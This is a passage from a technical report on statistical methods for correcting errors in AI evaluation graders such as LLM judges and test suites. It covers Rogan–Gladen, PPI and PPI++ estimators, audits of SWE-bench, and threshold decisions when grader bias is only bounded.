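| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.074 | 0.062 | 0.059 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.107 | 0.089 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.480 | 0.124 | 0.096 |

The 100 expert marks alone give 0.098. With the worst grader, Rogan–Gladen is useless and ordinary PPI is worse than using the expert marks alone, but PPI++ is no worse.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this ordering holds generally. (This is a different group from Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, who proved the impossibility result.) In large samples, PPI always has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect. PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as PPI, and for pass-or-fail verdicts it reaches the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can have without further assumptions.

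Their simulations gave similar results, with Rogan–Gladen intervals about ten times as wide as those of PPI++ for a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6. They then tried the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a random 10% of the votes as checks. These are the average lengths of the 90% intervals over 1,000 random splits:

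| Method | Interval length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 | Slightly above 90% |
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 | Close to 90% |

An interval that covers three quarters or more of the scale can be expected to contain the true value. But the PPI++ result is less impressive than it looks. Each comparison had 41 to 49 checked votes, and the ordinary 90% interval from that many votes alone is about 0.23 to 0.26 long, so the judges seem to have added nothing here. They were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and a team with similar judges might as well use only the checked votes.

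Unlike Rogan–Gladen, PPI and PPI++ require the checked trials to be a random sample of the trials the estimate is about. Suppose a team deliberately collects 50 true passes and 50 true failures from the example system, so the checked sample has a pass rate of 0.50 while the system's true rate is 0.45. If the team treated this sample as random, PPI++ would average 0.472 even with unlimited trials. Rogan–Gladen would still average close to 0.45, since it needs only the grader's error rates to be the same in the checked trials as in the trials the estimate is about. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by holding the test pass rate at 0.5 and varying the checked set's pass rate from 0.25 to 0.75. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, a team could in principle reuse the grader's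 error rates on another model if the grader errs equally often there.

### What a checked verdict is worth

With random checks and unlimited trials, the benefit of a grader depends on one number, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth:

ρ² = J²θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

PPI++ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ² compared with using the expert's marks alone, so matching its accuracy without the grader would take 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many expert marks. In the running example, ρ² is 0.56, so it would take 2.27 times as many.

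By the same algebra, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times the variance of an estimate from the expert's marks alone. Each checked verdict is therefore worth ρ²/(1 − ρ²) marks, exactly one fewer than with PPI++, because Rogan–Gladen doesn't use the checked sample as direct evidence about θ. In large samples, PPI++ amounts to averaging the Rogan–Gladen estimate with the checked sample's pass rate, each weighted by its precision.

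For the example grader, 100 checked verdicts are worth the following numbers of expert-marked trials on systems with different true pass rates:

| True pass rate θ | ρ² | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 17 | 117 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 65 | 165 |
| 0.45 | 0.56 | 127 | 227 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 129 | 229 |
| 0.95 | 0.33 | 50 | 150 |

The grader is almost no help at θ = 0.05. Only 5% of trials truly pass, and the grader passes about 19% of trials by mistake, so a pass verdict is weak evidence that a trial truly passed. A team that wanted to show a rate below 1 in 20 would do almost as well using only the expert's verdicts.

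*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends, as a rule of thumb, a judge with ρ² of at least 0.4. In its tests, that level gave about 1.5 times the effective number of human labels and corresponded to a Cohen's κ of about 0.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose κ on MT-Bench was 0.51 in the 21-judge evaluation, would fall short of that.

Comparing two versions of a system takes more than this. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) covers the case where both versions attempt the same tasks. The number of labels the judge saves then depends on the correlation between the difference in verdicts and the difference in true outcomes. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, it saves labels only to the extent that its mistakes on the two attempts are correlated, for instance because patches for a given task are hard to judge whichever version wrote them. Mistakes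 made on both attempts cancel when the team subtracts one result from the other.

### The factor of two

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method using only the verdicts and checks can reduce the number of expert marks needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true pass rate. Such a judge can at most halve the number of expert marks, however many trials it grades.

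They see this as the situation at the frontier, where a new model is better at its task than the older model judging it. For a judge with positive J, the proof can be short. Suppose agreement is no higher than θ. Then the judge fails at least as many true passes as true failures, so at least half of the trials it fails are true passes. Among the trials it passes, the share of true passes is at most 1, so it exceeds the share among the failed trials by at most one half. ρ² equals this difference multiplied by J, and J is at most 1, so ρ² can't exceed one half.

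The condition is strong, because a grader that passes everything already agrees with the truth on a share θ of trials. The theorem therefore covers graders that agree with the truth no more often than that. Swapping the labels "pass" and "fail" changes neither the agreement nor ρ², so the limit also applies when agreement is no higher than 1 − θ. For the example grader, the limit applies to systems with a true pass rate below about 0.17 or above 0.94.

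The theorem doesn't apply at θ = 0.45, where the grader agrees with the truth 86.75% of the time and the factor is 2.27. Near a threshold of one half, almost no useful grader meets the theorem's condition, but it is still hard to reduce the number of checks by much. If the grader errs equally often in both directions and θ is 0.5, doubling the value of each check requires an accuracy of 85.4%, and multiplying it by ten requires 97.4%.

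In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench in 2024, Dorner and colleagues found factors above the limit of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the factor for the strongest models stayed below two.

Results from newer judges are mixed. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, to find when the Rogan–Gladen correction would beat using the same labels for human evaluation alone. On Chatbot Arena, it did not do so for any of the seven at any true pass rate. The correction beats human evaluation alone exactly when ρ² is above one half, so PPI++ would also have gained less than a factor of two with those judges. On AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge, the correction beat human evaluation alone at some pass rates even with GPT-4.1-mini.

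So the factor of two is still a fair description of judging which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, but it doesn't necessarily apply to all graders. Dorner and colleagues exempt tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, which may well include programming problems with a good test suite. They also note that a team can sometimes do better by dividing the trials into groups and sampling each separately, though the 1/(1 − ρ²) limit still applies within each group.

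### Accepting a little bias

The limits above apply to unbiased estimators. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) allow some bias to reduce variance in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*.

They start from maximum likelihood, which chooses the values of θ, q1 and q0 that make all the observed verdicts, checked and unchecked, as probable as possible. In large samples this is as accurate as PPI++, but with few checks it can give implausible error rates. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, therefore restricts each error rate to a range. The default range is the middle 75% of a beta distribution computed from the checks with a uniform prior, so it narrows as checks are added. If the example grader passes 11 of 55 checked true failures, its estimated rate of wrong passes has to lie between about 0.15 and 0.27.

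Suppose a team assumes the example grader's sensitivity and specificity instead of estimating them. It gets the sensitivity right but uses a specificity of 0.85 when the true value is 0.80. With unlimited trials, its estimate has no variance but settles at 0.484 instead of 0.45, an error of 0.034 that more data can't remove. PPI++ with 50 checks still has a typical error of 0.047, and it needs about 92 checks before its error falls below the one caused by the wrong assumption.

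On a set of toxic comments and on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, the constrained method lowered the mean squared error modestly, by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. That is equivalent to checking roughly 10% more verdicts. Shen and colleagues also divided the trials by the judge's confidence and fitted each group separately. This lowered the error by up to 23% on the toxic comments and by more than 30% on SafeRLHF, equivalent to checking about 43% more verdicts. The gains were largest when few verdicts were checked.

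The method's theory covers error rates fixed at particular values, but doesn't extend to ranges computed from the same checks that go into the estimate. The experiments measure how far the point estimates fall from the truth, not how often a 95% interval around them would contain it. A team that wants the best single estimate from 50 checks has good reason to use the method. If the team has to show that a rate is above or below a threshold, PPI++ is the safer choice, because the theory behind its intervals doesn't depend on a guess about the grader.

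## How large grader errors are and how they vary between models

Published grader error rates vary widely, and even the direction of the error can change with the reference standard or the system being graded. A team that borrows these rates to save the expert time needed to check verdicts may therefore misjudge its own grader's errors.

### Test suites that reject correct code

In SWE-bench Verified, a model reads a description of an issue in an open-source project and changes the code to resolve it. The change has to pass two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set contains tests that failed before the fix, and the other checks that the rest of the code still works.

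OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had flaws that made them very hard or impossible to pass. In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one test suite imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The other 7 had miscellaneous problems.

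The 59.4% is the share of the 138 audited tasks found to be faulty, not the rate at which the tests reject correct code. OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing often. OpenAI's o3 consistently passed the other 362 tasks, so their tests accept at least some solutions. If none of those tests are faulty, the share for the whole benchmark is 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept bad code, because models tend to pass those.

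A faulty test doesn't give a wrong verdict every time. The number of wrong fails depends on what the model can solve and what it remembers from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django 4.1 had introduced that parameter. A model that had never seen the real fix would probably have failed with equally good code.

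OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A team of AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, or 27.4% of all public tasks. Human engineers, five per flagged task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. These counts leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

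"Broken" here covers errors in both directions, including tests that check so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. With 30% of tasks broken, a model that passed only sound tasks could score at most 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes will be correct solutions that happened to satisfy strict tests and others will be incomplete fixes, but the audit doesn't give the number of each. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, as expected, because it leaves out tests that are too easy to pass.

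Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated error rates per verdict by checking individual verdicts on 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. It ran ten model configurations three times each, which would make 900 trials, and had a language model decide whether each solution worked. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) reports that the tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

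It isn't clear whether the 8.5% and 24% are shares of all trials. If they are, the overall error rate is 32.5% and the bias is −0.155. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* supports this reading, since it describes the same audit as finding wrong verdicts on about a third of trials. But if 8.5% is the share of wrong solutions that passed and 24% the share of correct solutions that failed, the overall error rate can't exceed 24%. With half the solutions correct, the bias would be only −0.078.

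The figures are also rough. Tests tend to repeat the same mistakes across trials of a task, so 900 trials on 30 tasks may give little more information than 30 independent observations, and the 24% could then be off by 15 points. The reference was a language model, which makes errors too. Datacurve also has an interest in the outcome, and it reports error rates of 0.3% and 1.1% for its own benchmark.

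### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewers

Test suites look too lenient when judged by whether a project would accept the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) applies this standard to SWE-bench Verified. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches written by five AI models for 95 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they didn't know which patches came from people.

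The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction for a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. It assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. METR's intervals also treat the 68% as exact, although it is based on 47 patches and the true rate could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted rate for the model with 34% could then be between 43% and 63%.

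After the adjustment, the tests' pass rates were on average 24 points higher than the maintainers', and about half of the patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. The tests had passed 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%. If the tests never reject mergeable code, their specificity measured against the maintainers' judgment is about 0.65. Maintainers rejected some patches for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they didn't fix the issue or broke something else. The gap was similar when METR also counted patches that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable.

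METR tested the assumption about mergeable code on the 31 patches that had failed the tests. These patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one of them. This count isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks, because OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that would reject some correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular rejected patch was good enough to merge. The maintainers also turned down nearly a third of human work. With only 27 tasks, the true share of tasks with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as 19%.

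So a claim that these tests are too strict or too lenient means little unless it states the standard they're judged against. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that they can't write mergeable code. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The maintainers found differences between models that didn't show up in the test results. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. By the maintainers' standard, the tests therefore probably overstate GPT-5's performance more than Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

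### A gate that missed four defects in five

*Catching One in Five* covers an agent that takes food and drink orders in conversations of several turns. A language model judges the conversations, and an automatic gate decides whether each one passes. Reviewers also read the full transcripts, including the agent's actions. In one batch they found nine recurring defects, of which the gate had caught two (22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%). In the batch described earlier, where the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, the gate had passed all 100 conversations. The "one in five" in the title comes from a pooled estimate of about 18% across batches, which the paper treats as an order of magnitude.

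This low rate is due more to the gate than to the judge. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge flagged a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed none of them. The gate responds only to crashes, missing responses and a few fixed checks, not to the judge's scores. The judge's rubric also lacked a suitable category for most of what the judge flagged. It covered customer intent, brand voice and personalization, so the judge filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmation or cart contents under brand voice.

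Failing every conversation the judge wrote a note on would probably fail many of them wrongly. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, while two people labelled a sample of 80 and found defects in 15 and 9 respectively. They agreed on only 8 of the 16 conversations that either of them marked as defective, so careful readers miss defects too.

Because the gate misses so much, a reported failure rate of zero says almost nothing. A defective conversation is a true failure, so the share the gate catches is its specificity, q0. Suppose the gate never fails a good conversation. Then

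reported failure rate = q0 × true failure rate

After no failures in 100 conversations, the gate's long-run failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Dividing by q0 gives the highest true failure rate compatible with that result:

| Gate's specificity | Highest true failure rate after 0 fails in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4% |
| 0.55 | 5% |
| 0.22 | 13% |
| 0.063 | 47% |
| Under 0.029 | 100% |

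The two missed batches can't settle which row applies. The interval from 2 catches in 9 runs from 0.063 to 0.55, and 0 catches in 23 is compatible with a specificity of zero. (Those counts are of defects, whereas the formula needs a rate per conversation, so the match is only approximate.)

A nonzero failure rate is more informative, but it still needs a large correction. If a gate with a specificity of 0.20 fails 10% of conversations, the true failure rate is 50%, assuming the gate never fails a good one. If the gate also fails 5% of good conversations, the true rate is 33%.

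The gate's error rate also depends on the kind of defect. In the paper, defects visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or the wrong language, were easier to catch than those that require comparing several turns, such as an item in the cart that the customer never ordered. An agent whose mistakes mostly show up only across several turns would therefore look better than an equally faulty agent whose mistakes show up in one reply.

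### When bias cancels in a comparison

If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on two systems, A and B, it multiplies the true difference between them by J, as shown earlier:

p_A − p_B = J(θ_A − θ_B)

The measured difference has the right sign as long as J is positive.

If the error rates differ between the systems, there is an extra term. Write Δq1 for the sensitivity on A minus the sensitivity on B, and Δq0 for the same difference in specificity. Then

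p_A − p_B = J_B(θ_A − θ_B) + M, where M = θ_A Δq1 − (1 − θ_A) Δq0

M is the mismatch, the change in A's measured pass rate caused only by the grader treating A's work differently from B's. If M has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger in magnitude than J_B times that difference, the worse system gets the higher measured pass rate.

An eight-point difference in the grader's specificity between two systems can hide a five-point difference in their true pass rates. Let B be the example system, with a true pass rate of 0.45 and a grader pass rate of 0.5375, and let A have a true pass rate of 0.50. Suppose the grader passes 95% of true passes from both systems, but 20% of B's true failures and only 12% of A's, perhaps because A's mistakes are more obvious. A's grader pass rate is then 0.475 + 0.06 = 0.535, slightly below B's.

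A team that has checked only B's verdicts might use B's error rates to correct both systems. The Rogan–Gladen formula then subtracts the same constant from both pass rates and divides both by J_B, so the corrected difference is

(p_A − p_B)/J_B = (θ_A − θ_B) + M/J_B

The correction restores the true difference to full size, but it also divides the mismatch by J_B, so a J_B of 0.2 makes the mismatch five times as large. This shared correction cannot correct a wrong sign, because it only multiplies the raw difference by a positive number.

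### How borrowed error rates failed in biology

James Fiedler tested this on real answers in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. Their answers were scored against the answer key. A judge model saw each question and the small model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler calculated the corrections from checked verdicts on a random third of the questions and tested them on the rest.

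With Mistral Large as the judge, the checked questions gave these error rates:

| Subject | Answers from | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Gemma 3 | 0.746 | 0.348 | 0.094 |
| Biology | Qwen 2.5 | 0.988 | 0.395 | 0.382 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 3 | 0.887 | 0.509 | 0.397 |
| Mathematics | Qwen 2.5 | 0.947 | 0.569 | 0.516 |
| Law | Gemma 3 | 0.862 | 0.279 | 0.142 |
| Law | Qwen 2.5 | 0.842 | 0.342 | 0.184 |
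| Engineering | Gemma 3 | 0.705 | 0.637 | 0.342 |
| Engineering | Qwen 2.5 | 0.650 | 0.796 | 0.446 |

In biology, the judge passed nearly all of Qwen's correct answers but only three quarters of Gemma's. The shared correction applied Qwen's error rates to both models, as a team might do if it had labels for its current model and none for a challenger. The next table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's under each method:

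| Subject | True difference | Raw verdicts | Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's rates for both | Rogan–Gladen, own rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.002 | +0.149 |
| Mathematics | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 | −0.009 |
| Law | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | −0.130 | +0.011 |
| Engineering | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | −0.073 | +0.044 |

In biology, Gemma was actually almost five points better, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4 points. A team relying on that interval would have been confident, wrongly, that Gemma was worse.

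The mismatch formula accounts for most of this. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.766, the sensitivity gap was −0.242 and the specificity gap was −0.047, so

M = 0.766 × (−0.242) − 0.234 × (−0.047) = −0.174

With equal error rates, the judge would have measured a difference of about +0.018. Adding M gives a predicted raw difference of −0.16, and dividing that by Qwen's J of 0.382 gives a predicted corrected difference of −0.41. The actual differences were −0.127 and −0.330. Sampling error can account for the gaps between the predicted and actual figures, since the error rates came from one set of questions and the pass rates from another.

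Using each model's own error rates removes the mismatch, but for Gemma it means dividing by 0.094 (interval −0.056 to 0.247). The resulting interval for Gemma's accuracy spans the full range from 0 to 1, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.635 to +0.528.

PPI++ gave the right sign. It used each model's own checked verdicts, which avoided the mismatch, and it doesn't divide by J, which would have magnified one. But it overestimated Gemma's lead, and its interval of +0.059 to +0.237 excluded the true difference. PPI++ gives little weight to a judge this poor. With the full checked third, the best weight λ for Gemma is only about 0.05, so Gemma's estimate is almost entirely the share of correct answers in the checked sample. Gemma evidently did better on the checked questions than on the rest. Doubling the number of checks narrowed the interval but left the estimated lead nearly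 as high, at +0.142.

These judges had an unusually hard task. They had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but their verdicts were scored against whether the final answer matched the key. Rejecting a correct answer for thin reasoning therefore counted as an error. A judge given the correct answer would probably have a higher J, so the size of the biology result may not carry over to ordinary grading. The formula for M/J_B still applies because it holds for any grader.

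### What J and ΔJ can warn about

Fiedler recommends that teams report two diagnostics with intervals, J for each system and ΔJ, the difference in J between systems. Both were clear warning signs in biology, where J was close to zero for Gemma and ΔJ was −0.289 (interval −0.456 to −0.125).

A small mismatch in grader error between two models is enough to create a false winner when their true pass rates are nearly equal. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, at 0.738 and 0.735, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. This happened even though mathematics looked much safer, with a moderate J for both models and an interval for ΔJ (−0.253 to +0.016) that included zero. PPI++ estimated a difference of −0.009, and its interval of −0.084 to +0.059 contained the true difference.

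ΔJ can also be small when the mismatch is large, because it adds the gaps in sensitivity and specificity, and gaps with opposite signs cancel. Suppose a grader's sensitivity is 0.05 higher on A than on B and its specificity is 0.05 lower. ΔJ is zero, but both gaps raise A's observed pass rate, so M is 0.05 whatever A's true pass rate is. If J is 0.5, using B's error rates to correct A's observed pass rate overestimates the true rate by 10 percentage points.

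Something close to this happened in engineering. The judge accepted Gemma's wrong answers more often than Qwen's, with a specificity gap of −0.159, and was slightly better at recognizing Gemma's correct ones. The interval for ΔJ included zero, but the interval for the specificity gap didn't. The shared correction turned a true lead of 1.2 points into an estimated lead of 20.8. Fiedler says that an interval for ΔJ that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing a correction. Δq1 and Δq0 are more useful than their sum, ΔJ, and a team that has computed ΔJ already has both.

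A grader can measure the difference between two models accurately even when its score for each model is far off. In law, the judge gave the two models 0.723 and 0.698, when their true accuracies were 0.334 and 0.308. Both scores were 39 points too high, but the difference between them, +0.025, was almost exactly right. If the judge had had the same error rates on both models, with J near 0.18, the expected difference would have been only about +0.005. The accurate result therefore depended on unequal error rates or sampling error that happened to push the difference in the right direction. With a pass threshold of 0.50, the same verdicts would have wrongly passed both models.

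Neither diagnostic has a cutoff that makes a correction safe. In simulations with a J of 0.3 on one model and a true difference of 0.05, Fiedler found that the shared correction got steadily worse as ΔJ grew. When ΔJ reached 0.3, the corrected estimate had a larger bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected verdicts.

### Reusing error rates on another system

Lee and colleagues found that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the mix of true passes and true failures changes. A correction based on how often each verdict is right fails, because that frequency depends on the mix. The example grader's sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.95 and 0.80, but 82.6% of its pass verdicts are correct in a sample where half the trials truly pass, compared with 79.5% on the system with θ = 0.45.

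The condition is that both rates are the same in the checked sample and in the new trials. Lee and colleagues consider this realistic because teams usually use the same judge and prompt for both, but they acknowledge that it can fail if response length, response style or prompt type affects the judge and differs between the two sets. In the biology comparison, the sensitivity differed by 24 points between the two models even though the judge, prompt and questions were the same.

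Suppose a judge fails 90% of short wrong answers but only 60% of long ones. The checked sample's wrong answers are two thirds short, so the measured specificity is 0.80. The new system's wrong answers are two thirds long, so the specificity on its work is really 0.70. The sensitivity is 0.95 for both, and the system's true pass rate is 0.45. The grader passes 59.25% of its trials, and the correction with the old error rates gives

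(0.5925 − 0.20)/0.75 = 0.523

The corrected rate of 0.523 is above the threshold of 0.50, although the system's true pass rate is below it. More trials or more checks of the old kind would only make the team more confident in the wrong estimate.

Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group and then combining the results. In this example that would recover 0.45. This requires enough checks in both groups, and the long answers have a J of only 0.55, so the correction nearly doubles their sampling error. The team also has to know that the judge's error rates depend on length. It could not tell from the verdicts alone that the judge treats, say, confident wrong answers differently from hesitant ones.

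PPI++ does not avoid this problem, because it works better with poor graders only when it has checks of the system it is evaluating. If the checks come from another system, C, the estimate for A is C's true pass rate plus λ(p_A − p_C), where p_A and p_C are the pass rates the grader reports. If the grader has the same error rates on both systems, p_A − p_C is J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) times the true difference, so the estimate is right only if λ is 1/J. Fiedler shows that this value turns the formula into Rogan–Gladen.

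Testing whether two systems share error rates requires checks of both, which reduces the saving. To estimate the eight-point specificity gap in the earlier example (0.80 against 0.88) to within eight points at 95% confidence, a team needs to check about 160 true failures from each system. At a true pass rate near one half, this takes around 300 random checks per system, which is enough to correct each system separately.

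Replacing the judge takes much less work than replacing the system being graded, because a new system produces new answers that somebody has to mark. A team can run a new judge on the answers an expert has already marked and measure its error rates without any new expert work.

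## Which threshold decisions survive when grader error is only bounded

A team without enough checks to correct its pass rate may still be able to limit how wrong its grader can be. Suppose it can defend the claim that the grader bias B is at most β in either direction. The observed pass rate p̂ lies within the radius r of the grader pass rate p, at the stated confidence, and p lies within β of the true pass rate θ. So θ lies within r + β of p̂, which gives a rule with three outcomes:

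- Report "above" if p̂ − r − β is greater than the threshold τ.
- Report "below" if p̂ + r + β is less than τ.
- Otherwise report "undecided".

The observed pass rates that lead to "undecided" form the **undecided band**, which runs from τ − r − β to τ + r + β. Its width is 2(r + β). More trials shrink r, but the band never gets narrower than 2β.

The example grader has a bias of 0.0875 on the system with θ = 0.45, so β = 0.09 would be a correct bound. With 1,000 trials, the Hoeffding radius is 0.043 and the undecided band runs from 0.367 to 0.633. The observed pass rate will be close to 0.5375, so the team reports "undecided" almost every time. The rule that requires only the ordinary interval to lie above 0.50 led to a wrong "above" in 66% of runs of this size.

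A report can be wrong only if p̂ differs from p by more than r in one particular direction. If r is the 95% radius, that happens in at most 2.5% of runs.

If a result is undecided and p̂ is within β of the threshold, more trials will probably leave it undecided, and the team needs to learn more about its grader. If p̂ is farther away, more trials may be enough to settle the decision. With β = 0.09, an observed rate of 0.61 is undecided after 1,000 trials, but it would justify a decision of "above" after about 4,600 if it stayed at 0.61.

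### Gaps that more trials cannot resolve

Suppose the true pass rate is above the threshold by a gap Δ. In the worst case, the bias lowers the grader pass rate to τ + Δ − β and sampling error lowers the observed rate by another r. The team reports "above" only if the observed rate is still greater than τ + r + β. It is therefore sure to resolve the gap, at the stated confidence, only if

Δ > 2β + 2r

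Substituting r = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) and solving for n gives

n > 2 ln(2/δ)/(Δ − 2β)²

At 95% confidence, this is the number of trials needed:

| Bias bound β | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 0.15 | Gap of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,952 | 328 | 119 |
| 0.02 | 73,778 | 610 | 168 |
| 0.05 | No number is enough | 2,952 | 328 |
| 0.075 | No number is enough | No number is enough | 738 |
| 0.10 | No number is enough | No number is enough | 2,952 |

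For a gap of 0.15, allowing for a bias of 0.05 multiplies the number of trials required by nine, and allowing for 0.075 makes a guarantee impossible. Even with a perfect grader, a gap of 0.05 requires 2,952 trials. With a quarter as many, 738, the radius equals the gap, so the observed rate would clear the threshold by more than the radius in only about half of runs.

Econometricians have the same problem when they widen an interval to allow for a bias they can't test. Such an interval can't reliably detect effects within twice the bias bound of the value being tested, a range that Freeman (2026) calls a "dead zone" in *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals*. Freeman proves that this loss of power comes from the demand for honest coverage, so a better procedure can't avoid it.

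Suppose a system's true pass rate is τ + Δ and its grader has a bias of −β, so its grader pass rate is τ + Δ − β. A second system, exactly at the threshold τ, has the same grader pass rate if its grader has a bias of Δ − β, which is within the bound of ±β as long as Δ is at most 2β. The verdicts on the two systems then have the same distribution, so any procedure that rarely reports "above" for the system at the threshold will also rarely report it for the better one.

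If the grader has no bias, the team needs a gap of only β + 2r, so for Δ = 0.15 and β = 0.05 it needs 738 trials instead of 2,952. But it can't plan on the smaller number, because it doesn't know that the bias is zero. Freeman recommends reporting 2β, the half-width of the dead zone, alongside the interval. With β = 0.09, the team would state that its evaluation can't be relied on to show whether a pass rate within 0.18 of the threshold is above or below it, however many trials it runs.

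### Limits on sensitivity and specificity

A single β is a looser bound than necessary when the team knows something about each error rate, because the bias depends on θ. Suppose the team is confident that its grader's sensitivity is at least 0.90 and its specificity is at least 0.75. The bias could then be as high as +0.25 for a system that never succeeds and as low as −0.10 for one that always does. A β that covers every system must be 0.25, which gives an undecided band from 0.25 to 0.75 even with unlimited trials.

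Chen and colleagues, who proved that verdicts alone can't identify θ, derive much tighter bounds from the two minimum rates. Write a1 for the minimum sensitivity and a0 for the minimum specificity. The grader passes at least a share a1 of the true passes, so p is at least a1θ. It also passes at most all of the true passes and a share 1 − a0 of the true failures, so p is at most θ + (1 − a0)(1 − θ). Rearranging both inequalities gives

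(p + a0 − 1)/a0 ≤ θ ≤ p/a1

with both ends cut off at 0 and 1. This is the **identified range**, the set of true pass rates that remain possible with unlimited trials.

The bounds are sharp, meaning the team can't narrow them without more information. For any θ, varying the sensitivity between a1 and 1 and the specificity between a0 and 1 produces every grader pass rate from a1θ to θ + (1 − a0)(1 − θ). So for every θ within the bounds, some grader that meets both minimums would produce the observed p.

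The example system has p = 0.5375, so its identified range runs from 0.383 to 0.597. This range contains the true value of 0.45, but also the threshold of 0.50.

To apply the bounds directly to the observed pass rate, the team can work out what a system exactly at the threshold might score. With minimum sensitivity and perfect specificity, the grader would pass a1τ of its trials. With perfect sensitivity and minimum specificity, it would pass 1 − a0 + a0τ. Between these two values a grader pass rate is undecided, so the band has a width of

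(1 − a1)τ + (1 − a0)(1 − τ)

In the example, the band's width is 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175, and the band runs from 0.45 to 0.625. The system's rate of 0.5375 is exactly in the middle, so the team correctly leaves it undecided, even though the rate is above 0.50 and would stay above 0.50 with a million trials.

The radius then extends the band at each end:

| Trials n | Report "below" under | Report "above" over |
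|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.354 | 0.721 |
| 1,000 | 0.407 | 0.668 |
| 4,000 | 0.429 | 0.646 |
| Unlimited | 0.450 | 0.625 |

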